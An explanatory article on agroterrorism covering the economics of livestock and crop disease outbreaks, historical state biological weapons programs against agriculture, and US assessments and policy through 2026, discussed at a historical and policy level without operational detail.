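# Agroterrorism and whether AI makes it easier

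## What agroterrorism is and how crop and livestock disease causes economic damage

Agroterrorism is the deliberate introduction of an animal or plant disease to cause economic loss, fear or disorder. Many of these diseases cannot make people ill, but they threaten farm incomes, food prices, export earnings and public trust in food. American officials took a strong interest in the subject after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and since about 2023 the discussion has also covered whether AI systems could make such an attack easier.

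Definitions of agroterrorism vary. Kohnen (2002), in *Agroterrorism Prevention, Response, and Recovery*, limited the term to biological agents used against livestock, poultry or crops. *Agroterrorism in the U.S.* uses a wider definition that includes non-biological agents and food processing plants, which can cover many kinds of attack. In September 2025, Marty Vanier, a veterinarian who directs the National Agricultural Biosecurity Center in Kansas, gave Congress a short history of agroterrorism that included a cult's contamination of a restaurant salad bar in Oregon in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*, 2026). No farmer lost an animal in either attack, since the first was food tampering, which harms the people who eat the food, and the second targeted people by mail.

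The definition also depends on motive. *The urgent need for biosecurity education within the agribusiness sector* (Ibbotson and Shang, 2026) classes a deliberate act for financial or personal gain as "agro-crime". Cyberattacks on farms are also separate from agroterrorism, and Vanier treated both them and false information that way. In May 2025, a false report of screwworm, a livestock parasite, was on a Missouri radio station's website for only five minutes but still moved cattle futures. When a government uses crop or livestock disease against an enemy in war, it is usually called agricultural biological warfare, and several states once built stockpiles for this purpose.

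### Two diseases

Foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) is a viral disease of cattle, sheep, pigs and goats that rarely affects people. It causes fever, then blisters in the mouth and on the feet. Few adult animals die. According to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), by Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office, survivors can stay lame, breed badly and give less milk, and dairy herds suffer most. *Epidemiological characteristics and financial costs of the 1997 foot-and-mouth disease epidemic* reports that in Taiwan about 22% of the pigs on infected farms showed signs of disease and about 4% died, although the youngest piglets fared far worse. The disease is so feared because it is highly contagious, and animals can pass the virus on for days before they look ill.

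Wheat stem rust is a fungal disease that causes rust-coloured pustules on the plant's stems and leaves. The fungus takes water and nutrients the grain needs, and weakened stems fall over. A field that looked healthy a few weeks before harvest can produce little but shrivelled grain. The farmer loses a season's income and the money already spent on seed and fertilizer, but keeps the land and can sow again.

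### From a sick animal to a national loss

The size of an FMD outbreak depends heavily on how soon somebody notices it. In 1981 British officials warned farmers that wind might carry the virus from Brittany to the Isle of Wight. One farmer reported a case promptly, and the outbreak ended on that farm. In 2001 nobody had warning, and at least 57 farms already had the virus when a laboratory confirmed the first case.

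Once a laboratory confirms the disease, the government bans the movement of animals. The ban slows the spread of the virus, but it also stops healthy farms from selling their animals, which then run short of feed and space. Vets kill the infected herds and any others they believe were exposed to the virus, and the government compensates the owners.

FMD is a notifiable disease, meaning that a country must report it internationally, and buyers commonly respond by suspending imports. Kohnen pointed out that a single case of some diseases can halt exports at once. After an outbreak in Namibia in September 2026, the European Union suspended imports of Namibian beef, closing a market that had taken 80.7% of the previous year's shipments (Ncube, *Namibia Beef Exports Hit by EU Foot-and-Mouth Suspension*, 2026). In neighbouring Botswana, the president said the same year that FMD had halted beef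 exports, and the state committed US$7.1 million in response (The Rio Times, *Botswana Commits US$7 Million to Beef Crisis*, 2026).

Meat that cannot be exported has to be sold at home, which pushes prices down, so even farmers hundreds of miles from the nearest case lose money. *Livestock health and disease economics* notes that shoppers gain from the lower prices as long as they trust the meat. If they stop trusting it, demand drops and prices fall further. Exports recover slowly because the country has to show that the virus is gone, and each importing country decides for itself when to resume trade. By then, buyers may have found other suppliers.

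Most of these losses come from how governments and customers respond to the disease, and comparatively little from the illness itself. In simulated Danish epidemics, *Improving the Effect and Efficiency of FMD Control* found that lost exports drove the total cost. Countries that already have export markets have good reason to spend a great deal to keep them, because countries where FMD is endemic carry a permanent burden of lost milk, dead young stock and treatment, and stay shut out of the best-paying markets. After Uruguay was recognized as free of FMD in 1996, access to the United States market alone brought it an estimated $20 million a year in extra revenue. For Bolivia and Thailand, the same review reports, eradication would pay for itself only if it opened export markets.

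### Britain in 2001

Britain's epidemic is the best-documented case. An official vet suspected the disease in pigs at an Essex abattoir on 19 February 2001. By then the pig farm in Northumberland where the epidemic most likely began had probably had the virus for several weeks. From there it had reached sheep on neighbouring farms, and the symptoms in sheep are faint and easy to miss. Sheep from one of those farms went to market on 13 February, and over the following days markets and livestock dealers spread the disease across the country, as far as Devon. The government banned all livestock movements on 23 February. The last case came on 30 September. These are the official figures, from the National Audit Office:

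| Item | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Farms and other premises declared infected | 2,026 |
| Further premises where animals were killed as a precaution | over 8,000 |
| Animals killed to control the disease | 4.2 million |
| Animals killed for welfare reasons or for want of a market | 2.3 million |
| Direct cost to the public sector | over £3 billion |
| Net cost to farming and the food chain | about £0.6 billion |
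| Revenue lost by tourism and its suppliers | £4.5–5.4 billion |
| Net effect on the whole economy | under 0.2% of GDP (less than £2 billion) |

About four in five of the premises where animals were killed to control the disease were never listed as infected. The 2.3 million animals in the fourth row were killed because movement and export bans had stranded them, not to control the disease. The previous big epidemic, in 1967–68, involved more infected premises (2,364), but only 442,000 animals were slaughtered. The gap is partly due to the difference between dairy herds and large sheep flocks, and partly due to the 2001 policy of killing animals on farms next to infected ones. Many farmers fought that policy, but the agriculture department maintained that it saved many animals from infection.

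Tourism suffered the largest private losses. Visitors stayed away from the countryside after local authorities closed footpaths and television showed burning carcasses. Contingency planners had given little thought to this effect.

Britain lost far less than the £8 billion or more that people often get by adding the public and private costs together. Nearly £1.4 billion of the public money compensated farmers for losses that would otherwise have counted as private, and many of the tourists who avoided Cumbria spent their money in seaside towns instead. This is why the Treasury's net figure is much smaller, although hotel owners in Cumbria still lost that business. The United Kingdom regained its disease-free status on 22 January 2002, and the European Commission lifted the last export restrictions two weeks later, almost a year after the first case.

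### Taiwan in 1997

Taiwan lost far more through trade. In 1996 it was the world's third-largest pork exporter. *Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spreads Chaos in Pork Markets* (1997), published in the American market bulletin *Livestock and Poultry: World Markets and Trade*, reports that Taiwan exported roughly 30% of its pork and sent over 95% of those exports to Japan. Foot-and-mouth disease arrived in 1997, probably with smuggled pigs, and Japan banned Taiwanese pork.

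*Epidemiological characteristics and financial costs of the 1997 foot-and-mouth disease epidemic* put the cost of the epidemic itself at $378.6 million, covering compensation, vaccines, carcass disposal and lost market value. With the Japanese ban, the expected cost to the pig industry rose to about $1.6 billion. If the larger figure includes the smaller, the ban accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives $6.6 billion for the same epidemic. Such gaps are normal in this literature because, as the FAO warns, a quoted "cost" usually covers only some of the components.

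Taiwan took a generation to recover, becoming free of foot-and-mouth disease without vaccination only in 2020, according to *Strategies for Transboundary Swine Disease Management in Asian Islands*. Taiwan News reported that the agriculture ministry was still working afterward to get fresh pork back into Japan.

### The American estimate of $25 to $60 billion

The United States last had foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) in 1929, so it has no modern outbreak to measure. In September 2025, Daniel Wims, president of Alabama A&M University, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that 23 years earlier the chairman of the Joint Economic Committee had put the immediate cost of an agroterrorism incident at $25 billion to $60 billion, or as much as $106 billion after inflation.

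Wims named no document. The likely source is the Joint Economic Committee's *The Economic Costs of Terrorism* (2002), which has the right year, the right chairman and this exact range. But *The Economic Costs of Terrorism* gives the range as economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's estimate of the lives and property lost on September 11, and it does not mention agroterrorism. If this is his source, the number has nothing to do with farms, and adjusting it for inflation does not correct that.

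He also said that an outbreak like Britain's would cost American taxpayers "up to" $60 billion in his written statement, and "in excess of" $60 billion when he spoke. The written wording closely matches *Agroterrorism* (2007), a National Institute of Justice article that credits a 2004 paper from the US Department of Agriculture. This estimate is better sourced, but it is over twenty years old and the article gives only its upper end. The article also overstates how many cows Britain destroyed, giving a figure of more than four million. Britain had nine million cattle at the time, and the cull killed about 7% of the UK's, according to *The economic impacts of foot and mouth disease*, while most of the animals killed were sheep.

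Other estimates are lower. Segarra (2002), in *Agroterrorism*, a briefing for Congress, cited experts who expected a single attack with a highly contagious livestock disease to cost $10 billion to $30 billion. Actual outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) in countries previously free of it have cost between $500 million and almost $10 billion. The American livestock sector is much larger than Britain's or Taiwan's. A bad outbreak in the United States could therefore plausibly cost more than $10 billion, particularly if export markets stayed closed for long, but the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

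### Why crops are different

A stem rust epidemic faces more obstacles. Plant breeders have put resistance genes into most modern wheat, and farmers can spray fungicide if they see the disease in time. The fungus needs moisture and warmth, so a dry spell can stop it, and it needs living plants, so harvest ends the season's epidemic in any one place. Even so, in 1953 and 1954 a new strain destroyed much of the durum wheat, which is used for pasta, on the northern Great Plains of the United States. Ug99, a strain identified in Uganda in the late 1990s, overcame a resistance gene that much of the world's wheat relied on. Breeders responded to both strains with new varieties, which take years to develop.

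Rust damages the harvest directly, so the crop itself makes up more of the economic loss than the animals do in a livestock outbreak. Grain from a rusted field can usually still be sold, even if its quality is poor, though some other crop diseases do lead importers to refuse shipments. Farmers whose fields escape the disease may profit from the higher price.

Asha George, who directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private American panel of former officials, asked the same hearing to imagine shops with no bread or flour after a wheat disease swept the country. This is a fair picture of public alarm but hard to believe as a forecast for the United States, which grows several kinds of wheat in different regions and seasons and exports a large share of the crop. A failed harvest would cut those exports first. American shoppers would pay more for bread, but the shortage would fall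 on poor countries that import their wheat, where people already spend much of their income on food and a price rise can cause hunger.

### Natural or deliberate

A virus spreads the same way however it was introduced. Vanier told the hearing that "Mother Nature is the most accomplished terrorist" and that natural, accidental and deliberate introductions all call for the same response, which is to identify the disease, find out where it is, then control or eliminate it. A suspected attack adds a criminal investigation, but vets do the same work and importers have the same reasons to close their markets. This is a strong argument for spending on diagnosis and surveillance even if one thinks attacks are unlikely, because both also help in natural outbreaks.

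It also makes an attack hard to recognize. In March 2025, Hungary had its first FMD outbreak in more than fifty years. The following month the prime minister's chief of staff, Gergely Gulyás, said that "we may be dealing with an artificially engineered virus", and The Independent reported the suggestion of a "biological attack". The European Union's reference laboratory then sequenced 33 samples from Hungary and Slovakia. EASVO's *PAFF Committee reviews source of FMD outbreaks in Hungary and Slovakia*, a notice from a European association of official vets, reports that all of them traced back to a single introduction of a virus closely related to one found in Pakistan in 2018. This is evidence against engineering, because the virus appears to be related to ones already in circulation. The sequencing doesn't show how the virus reached a Hungarian cattle farm or whether anyone introduced it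 deliberately. The British government's assessment, Defra's *FMD in Slovakia and Hungary*, listed the exact origin and route as unknown.

Even Britain's huge investigation of its 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak could identify only a "most likely" source, a pig farm that fed its animals unprocessed swill. Investigators relied on the age of the animals' lesions and records of livestock sales, because genetic evidence alone would not have been enough. By 2005, according to its article *Protecting America*, the FBI had scientists working on ways to tell deliberately introduced pathogens from natural ones. In April 2026, *Agricultural Security Considerations for the U.S. Corn Belt* (Hoard, Williams and Luckey, 2026) still recommended that the United States invest in the means to attribute an attack on its farms.

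## State programs against crops and livestock, 1915 to 1992

Historians of the first modern campaign against farm animals also struggle to tell deliberate from natural disease. From 1915 to 1918 the German army tried to infect the horses, mules and other animals that its enemies were buying abroad. Armies still moved their guns and supplies by horse, and the United States alone shipped more than 750,000 horses to the Allies. *The Role of Scientific Discovery* (Davison 2005) lists secret operations in the United States, Romania, Spain, Norway and Argentina, and some on the Western Front. German agents used anthrax and glanders, a bacterial disease of horses that can also kill people.

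The army's General Staff ran the campaign without civilian oversight. It reasoned that infecting animals did not break the 1907 Hague Convention on the laws of war, according to *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2024). The General Staff refused to infect people. When an officer proposed in 1916 that airships drop plague bombs on English ports, the chief medical officer answered that Germany would "no longer deserve to exist as a nation".

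The best-documented operation took place in the United States. Anton Dilger, a doctor born in Virginia and trained in Heidelberg, grew bacteria in a rented house in Washington in the winter of 1915–16, and other agents hired dockworkers to infect animals awaiting shipment. Dilger returned to Germany in January 1916. By then, the New York police were already asking about plots to poison horses. *Tony's Lab* (Pfeiffer 2017), an article in the magazine of the US National Archives, relies mainly on the records of the commission that settled American claims against Germany after the war. These include testimony that former agents gave more than ten years later.

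Nobody knows how many animals the campaign killed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biowarfare Against Agriculture* puts the number of horses sickened in the United States at more than 3,500. Pfeiffer cites later estimates of thousands killed, but thinks the losses made no significant difference to the war. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) concludes that the German attempts apparently failed. Davison calls the effect "impossible to assess", and his argument is the strongest. More than 58,000 French army horses are thought to have caught glanders naturally during the war, so a few thousand extra cases would be very hard to pick out. The General Staff also destroyed most of its papers on the program when the war ended.

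The evidence from other countries is just as uneven. In Romania, the cultures arrived on the day the country entered the war against Germany, and German agents buried them in the garden of their legation, where they were found a month later. Nikolakakis and colleagues attribute the deaths of 200 mules in Argentina to the campaign. Norway has the best physical evidence, because the police kept some of the material they seized from a German agent, and scientists found anthrax in it in the late 1990s. Nobody has substantiated a French report that German agents infected 4,500 mules in Mesopotamia. Many Americans believed that German agents were spreading disease in the United States, including the 1918 influenza, but Givens (2023) shows in *The German Plague* that these stories were false.

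France ran a smaller sabotage campaign. In 1923 a French vet told a government commission that during the war he had prepared infectious material for use against horses.

### Programs before and during the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, but governments could still develop and stockpile them. Several signatories reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the treaty amounted to a promise not to strike first. Over the next twenty years, most biological weapons research concerned human diseases, and work on livestock and crops was secondary.

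Governments did much of this work because they feared other countries' programs, often mistakenly. France began its program in the early 1920s because of intelligence about German research, and by 1939 its scientists were studying rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease. The German invasion ended the program in 1940. A leading German bacteriologist then became convinced, partly by French records, that biological warfare was practical. German scientists experimented with the foot-and-mouth virus and worked on vaccines against it, but Hitler banned all offensive research in 1942. In Davison's account, German efforts were too limited and disorganized to count as an offensive program.

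Britain set up a committee on biological warfare in 1936 and began offensive work after war broke out. Under Operation Vegetarian, it planned to infect German cattle and sheep with anthrax if Germany attacked with biological weapons. It never carried out the plan. Grunden and Tuovinen report that anthrax tests on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, killed all 80 sheep involved. The government had requisitioned the island in 1940 and sold it back to the owner's heirs in 1990, the year it declared Gruinard free of anthrax.

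In Canada, Frederick Banting, a co-discoverer of insulin, spent several years urging an unenthusiastic government to prepare defences and a means of retaliation, and eventually won approval for limited experiments. The United States started its formal program in 1943, and its main research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland employed about 4,000 people. The Americans studied several plant diseases alongside human ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Canada and the United States also secretly developed rinderpest as a weapon, though there is no evidence that either used it.

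Japan had by far the largest program of the period, with more than 10,000 staff by one estimate. Its best-known branch, Unit 731, experimented on prisoners and killed thousands of them. From 1936, a separate branch, Unit 100, worked mainly on animal and plant diseases. Japan was the only country to wage large-scale biological warfare in these years, mostly against Chinese civilians. Estimates of the dead and injured range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

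Its attacks on farming are much harder to establish. Davison includes anthrax and glanders among the diseases that Japanese units spread in China between 1939 and 1942, but considers the results unclear. Captured staff told Soviet interrogators that Unit 100 had contaminated water along the Soviet border, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, found no information on whether this had any effect. The witnesses also had reasons to distort their accounts, since some were defendants in a 1949 Soviet trial and others were giving American officials their data in exchange for immunity.

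The Soviet Union had begun its own program in the late 1920s. In 1935 the Moscow Institute of Foot and Mouth Disease took part in tests on an island in Lake Seliger, northwest of Moscow. Some of the information about Soviet work before 1941 comes from German interrogations of Soviet prisoners, and part of it proved wrong.

### The American stockpile, 1951 to 1969

After the war the United States put more effort into weapons against crops. Between 1951 and 1969 it produced and stockpiled the fungi that cause wheat stem rust, rye stem rust and rice blast, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

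The main targets were wheat in the western Soviet Union, especially Ukraine, and rice in Asia, chiefly China, according to researchers quoted in *How Washington developed weapons of mass starvation*, an article in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left. The newspaper is openly hostile to American policy, but the researchers note that many details of the program are now declassified, and the targets they name fit the diseases in the stockpile.

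The purpose had changed since the First World War. German saboteurs had made horses at ports sick to deprive armies of transport, which did little direct harm to civilians. A weapon against a staple crop makes food scarce, and civilians usually go hungry before soldiers do. The same researchers argued that the resulting famine could harm people as much as anthrax released over a city, and that the poor would suffer most.

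It is uncertain whether the stockpile could have caused such a famine, because dry weather and resistant varieties would have limited a rust attack just as they limit a natural epidemic. There is no confirmed case of the United States using the weapons.

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program, including its work on crops. In his announcement, he described their effects as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. Most of the documents behind the decision are now public, so this is the easiest part of the history to check.

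### The Biological Weapons Convention

Nixon's decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. According to *Informing resilience building*, a paper about a United Nations tool for detecting attacks on agriculture, the convention's members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. This closed the main gap in the Geneva Protocol, which had banned only the use of such weapons.

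The Convention covers agricultural weapons because Article I refers to "microbial or other biological agents" and does not limit the ban to agents that harm people. It prohibits a wheat fungus intended as a weapon just as it prohibits plague intended as one. *Agricultural Biowarfare and Bioterrorism* (Wheelis, 2000) says the phrase could also cover insect pests, although at that time the members had never said so explicitly.

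Whether an agent is legal under the Convention depends on its purpose. A government may keep foot-and-mouth virus to produce vaccines, or grow rust to test new varieties of wheat, and both are normal work in agricultural science. An inspector who found the virus in a laboratory would still have to work out what it was for. The Convention has no mandatory verification system, so there are no such inspectors. Grunden and Tuovinen point out that it also lacks real means of enforcement and depends largely on trust.

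### Ekologiya

The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons program when it signed the Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The agricultural branch, code-named Ekologiya (Russian for "ecology"), was under the Ministry of Agriculture.

Descriptions of the Soviet program Ekologiya differ on its dates. Rimmington, in *The Soviet Union's Agricultural Biowarfare Programme*, dates it from 1958 to 1991 and considers it the largest offensive program against agriculture in history. He also writes that some apparently civilian factories had spare capacity to make weapons in wartime. The Federation of American Scientists says the program started in the 1960s and had about 10,000 staff. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia's Agricultural BW in the Soviet Program (1973‐1992)* (2011) lists diseases of cattle,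 pigs, poultry, wheat, rye, maize and rice.

That list has only two sources, an earlier chapter by Rimmington and the memoirs of Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a senior official in Biopreparat. That supposedly civilian organization worked mainly on weapons against people, so agriculture was not Alibek's field. Zilinskas co-wrote a long history of the Soviet program, based largely on interviews with former Biopreparat staff, their memoirs and Russian journalism. Some of the staff knew about Ekologiya only because military scientists had talked about it, sometimes in relaxed moments. The official documents are still classified, and the officers who ran the program have kept silent or denied that it was offensive.

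There is nevertheless good evidence that Ekologiya existed. Several witnesses described it, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons program in violation of the Convention. His admission does not confirm the details, so the staff figure and the list of diseases are best read as informed reports. Claims about how much damage the weapons could have done are weaker still, since there is no confirmed case of their use.

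The size of the program is also poor evidence that the weapons would have worked. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. According to Zilinskas, scientists who wanted to catch up in genetic engineering won support by stressing its military uses. Soviet leaders also believed that the United States had never stopped its own program, despite Nixon's renunciation. American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a secret program, which may have strengthened this belief.

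Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992. In 2014, Milton Leitenberg, Zilinskas's co-author, told Congress that it was still unknown whether or when the program had definitively closed (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

### Iraq and the contested allegations

Iraq worked on wheat cover smut, a fungal disease that spoils the grain, during its war with Iran in the 1980s. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Iraq field-tested it in 1985 and 1988 and describes Iranian wheat as the target. Wheelis says only that Iraq "presumably" meant the weapon for Iran. Neither source reports that Iraq used it.

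Accusations of actual use are common, but few are well supported. Several involve the Colorado potato beetle, which strips the leaves from potato plants. There are unproven reports that both sides used it in the First World War, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union accused the United States of dropping it on fields. Grunden and Tuovinen found no physical evidence for the Cold War charge. They do accept that Germany released beetles on the Isle of Wight in 1943, but this is hard to reconcile with Davison's finding that Hitler's ban covered sabotage and that Germany carried out none. The beetle was also already spreading across Europe without help, so the Isle of Wight case should count as unproven too.

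Cuba has accused the United States of 12 biological attacks on its people, animals and crops. At least one accusation was neither proved nor disproved, although the Federation of American Scientists reports that investigations proved the accusations unfounded. In that case, Cuba blamed an insect infestation on an American aircraft that had flown over the island in 1996, and took its complaint through the Convention's consultation process. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make his plane visible to a Cuban airliner, and the insect was already present on neighbouring islands. The countries that reviewed the case in 1997 could not reach a definite conclusion.

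Carus (2015) reviewed the literature in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* and found that some supposed attacks never happened and others have little evidence behind them.

### States and small groups

Every major state biological weapons program known to Wheelis included work against agriculture, so governments with very different aims thought these weapons worth paying for, though they seldom used them. The German campaign of 1915–18 is the clearest confirmed case of a state attacking livestock, and no state is confirmed to have used a crop disease in war.

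This history is a poor guide to what a small group could do. The large programs had thousands of staff, their own test sites and no risk of arrest by local police, and their goals included ruining the harvest of a whole region. A small group would have none of those advantages, but it might be satisfied with far less damage.

Dilger's operation is the nearest historical parallel, since a few people ran it from a private house. But it depended heavily on his training. Pfeiffer reports that an earlier German agent had failed in May 1915 because he did not know enough microbiology. After Dilger left, a colleague without his medical and scientific knowledge moved the work to St. Louis, where it failed. Both men who failed had the German government's support.

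## US assessments and policy from 2001 to 2026

Around 2001, several American analysts argued that a small group could do great damage to farming without a state's resources. Casagrande (2000) made the boldest case in *Biological Terrorism Targeted at Agriculture*, calling an attack on agriculture a "high-consequence, high-probability" event. Policymakers then regarded a catastrophic biological attack on people as a "high-consequence, low-probability event", because such weapons are extremely hard to make and few terrorists want to kill thousands. Casagrande, a doctoral student in biology at MIT, thought neither reason applied to attacks on farms.

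Much of his argument was about trade. An FMD outbreak in Canada in 1951–52 infected only 2,000 animals, but embargoes cost Canadian farmers about a thousand times as much as the clean-up, so even a small outbreak could be ruinous. He also thought hostile governments might be tempted to try such an attack, since the United States was unlikely to start a full-scale war over economic damage.

Wheelis, Casagrande and a colleague were more careful in 2002, writing that attacks on livestock or crops are much easier to carry out than attacks on people and potentially very costly, but "unlikely to cause terror" (abstract posted by the Virtual Biosecurity Center as *Biological Attack on Agriculture*, 2011). In *Hitting America’s Soft Underbelly*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, Chalk (2004) agreed that attacking farms would take less skill than attacking people. He found weaknesses in disease reporting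 and veterinary training, but conceded that "vulnerability does not equate to risk".

That concession matters because a study of weaknesses can show how much damage an attack might do, but not that anyone is likely to try. Casagrande judged an attack highly probable because it would be easy and a range of people might want one, but he had almost no actual attacks to count. Jim Cook, a wheat researcher who sat on a National Research Council panel on the subject, thought an attack was unlikely but would always be possible (The Scientist's *Agro-terrorism threat*).

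The warnings were also about budgets. According to Casagrande, Congress had just appropriated $10 billion to fight terrorism, and the Department of Agriculture had asked for $15.9 million for its counterterrorism work. The House approved $2.9 million and the Senate $3.6 million. A 1998 presidential directive on critical infrastructure had left out farming, which the government added only after September 11.

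### A short list of attacks

*Food Security as National Security* (2026), a student review from the University of Virginia, cites a 2013 count of four documented cases of agroterrorism in about 65 years. In the most frequently mentioned case, members of the Mau Mau, a movement fighting British rule in Kenya, poisoned 33 cattle at a mission station in 1952. They used a toxic plant rather than a disease, so the harm could not spread from one animal to another.

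The evidence that terrorists have considered using disease is somewhat better. In 2002 American forces raided an al-Qaeda safe house in Afghanistan and found manuals about a possible attack on US agriculture, according to *The Rabbit Hole* (Beck, 2026), an article for the legal news site Court Watch. The manuals show that al-Qaeda was interested, but not that it had a disease agent or had begun an operation. There has been no confirmed large attack on American farms since the German sabotage of the First World War.

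One case supports the view that private individuals can spread an animal disease. In the 1990s, farmers in New Zealand appear to have illegally introduced a virus to kill the rabbits overrunning their land. Casagrande used the case to argue that terrorists could do something similar, but the farmers had far more experience with animals and land than most terrorists have.

### Why there have been so few

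The most convincing explanation is that few people want to attack agriculture. Terrorists usually want to kill people or win attention, and a cattle disease would kill no one and produce slow, confusing news about export certificates. Asha George of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense disagreed, telling the House Committee on Homeland Security in September 2025 that terrorists want an emotional response and that empty bread shelves would certainly produce one. But an attack is unlikely to empty American shelves, for the reasons given earlier, and a group that wanted such a response has had many simpler ways to get it.

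Some people have a grievance against farming itself, and *Food Security as National Security* lists militant animal-rights groups and disgruntled employees among the possible attackers. An animal-rights group would have to accept that the government would respond to an outbreak by killing the animals the group wanted to protect. A disgruntled employee probably wants to hurt one employer rather than a national industry.

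Lack of skill may also explain part of the record. Anton Dilger, who grew bacteria for the German campaign in the United States, was a trained doctor, and two other German agents without his scientific knowledge failed. Casagrande and Chalk, by contrast, thought that an attacker would need little expertise. The shortage of attacks suggests either that they were right and very few people want to carry one out, or that an attack is harder than they believed. In both cases, the record has not supported the "high-probability" half of Casagrande's claim.

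Chalk wrote that the United States had escaped major farm disasters "more by luck than by design", and luck cannot be ruled out. If the chance of a major attack had been 10% every year, there would have been only about a 7% chance of going 25 years without one. At 2% a year, that chance would have been about 60%. The absence of a major attack is therefore strong evidence against a high annual risk but very weak evidence against a low one. Even a low risk is worth some preparation, because a single outbreak could cost billions.

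This arithmetic depends on somebody noticing an attack. George told the committee there was "probably more of it going on than any of us realize", and complained that the country had no national system for tracing an outbreak to a culprit. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the plant pathologist James Stack makes a similar point about the Cuban accusations. Since 2002 epidemiologists have devised several scoring systems for telling deliberate outbreaks from natural ones, but nearly all are for human disease.

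Undetected attacks explain the absence of recorded sabotage by governments or criminals better than they explain the absence of recorded terrorism. A state might be pleased if people blamed an outbreak on nature, but a terrorist group that wanted publicity would claim it, giving investigators something to check. George offered no example of a hidden attack, so her remark supports improving investigations but not raising the estimate of how many attacks there have been.

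### Laws and directives, 2002 to 2022

After September 11, Congress passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 that gave the Food and Drug Administration more authority over food and tightened security for dangerous agents and toxins (Congressional Research Service, 2007). In 2000, the strict registration rules had covered only 24 agents dangerous to people. A laboratory working on a disease that affected only plants or livestock needed just a permit from the Department of Agriculture.

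The 2002 law extended the stricter controls to listed animal and plant pathogens by making them select agents. Laboratories that hold select agents must register with the government and follow security rules, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. These rules cover theft and misuse at American laboratories but not natural outbreaks, which have caused nearly all the losses so far.

When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it gave the department the job of inspecting farm goods at the border. Customs and Border Protection now has more than 2,800 agriculture specialists. Suzette Kelly, an official at the agency, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in February 2026 that they had seized about 1.7 million prohibited plant and animal products and intercepted more than 100,000 pests in the 2025 fiscal year. Most of this work is routine quarantine, and the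 totals do not show how much of what inspectors found, if any, was meant to do harm.

In January 2004 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 9, which set a national policy for defending food and farming. It told federal agencies to assess weak points, track diseases and build a stockpile of veterinary supplies that could reach an outbreak within 24 hours. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that nobody was overseeing the government's overall progress on the directive, although at least nine agencies had duties under it.

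The agencies did create the stockpile. George reported that it received $6.5 million in 2025, compared with $980 million for the national stockpile of medical supplies for people. Most countries would spend more on protecting people than cattle, so the gap alone does not prove that the veterinary stockpile is too small. Her broader and stronger complaint is that the Department of Agriculture has no dedicated emergency fund and has to borrow when an outbreak comes, as it did for bird flu.

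The Securing Our Agriculture and Food Act of 2017 made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for coordinating its own work on threats to farming. According to AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, the law formalized cooperation that several agencies had already begun. The duty then moved from one office to another. George testified that the latest, the Office of Health Security, neither coordinated the work nor had the staff and money to do so. She added that the Department of Agriculture did not share with Homeland Security the disease data it received from states and industry.

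Five months later Ashley Grant, an adviser at that office, told the same committee that the office did lead and coordinate the work. Her main example was an exercise in El Paso in January 2026, in which more than 250 people rehearsed for the arrival of screwworm, which was spreading north through Mexico. The exercise exposed laboratory bottlenecks and a need to reach more people outside government. It is good evidence that the office is active, but Grant gave no figures for staff or money, so George's criticism stands.

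In 2023 the National Agricultural Biosecurity Center, working with the Department of Homeland Security, surveyed emergency agencies in 155 counties across 31 states. These agencies would have to close roads and help move carcasses in the first days of an outbreak. Nearly half had fewer than five employees, and nearly half had received no briefing on lead agencies' plans for a farm emergency.

President Joe Biden replaced the 2004 directive in November 2022 with National Security Memorandum 16, which made Homeland Security responsible for assessing risks to food and farming with the Departments of Agriculture and Health and Human Services. Jeff Cooper, who manages some of this work, told Congress in February 2026 that basic data on many agricultural diseases were still "limited or incomplete". He described Homeland Security's models at length but did not estimate how likely an attack was,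 and there is still no public official estimate.

### From Plum Island to Kansas

For decades the United States has studied FMD only at a laboratory on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, where the sea is an extra barrier to the virus spreading. The laboratory also confirms suspected cases of foreign animal diseases. The Department of Homeland Security decided to replace its ageing buildings with a new laboratory, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, in Manhattan, Kansas, in the middle of cattle country.

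In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not shown that scientists could study FMD as safely on the mainland as on the island. The following year a National Research Council panel used the department's own figures to calculate a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection over the laboratory's 50-year life. The department strengthened the design and produced a far lower estimate, which a second panel considered too optimistic about human error.

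The government opened the building in 2023. In September 2025 Marty Vanier, whose centre is in the same city, said that the confirmation laboratory was still on Plum Island but would move "soon". She warned that the country could not export susceptible livestock or their products without the laboratory.

### Farm security since 2025

In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture launched the National Farm Security Action Plan. It covers plant and animal health and research security, as well as foreign ownership of farmland, supply chains and fraud in food-aid programs. In *America's Farms Are a Front in the New Cold War*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bean (2026) welcomed the plan as the end of an era when Washington treated farming mainly as a matter of subsidies.

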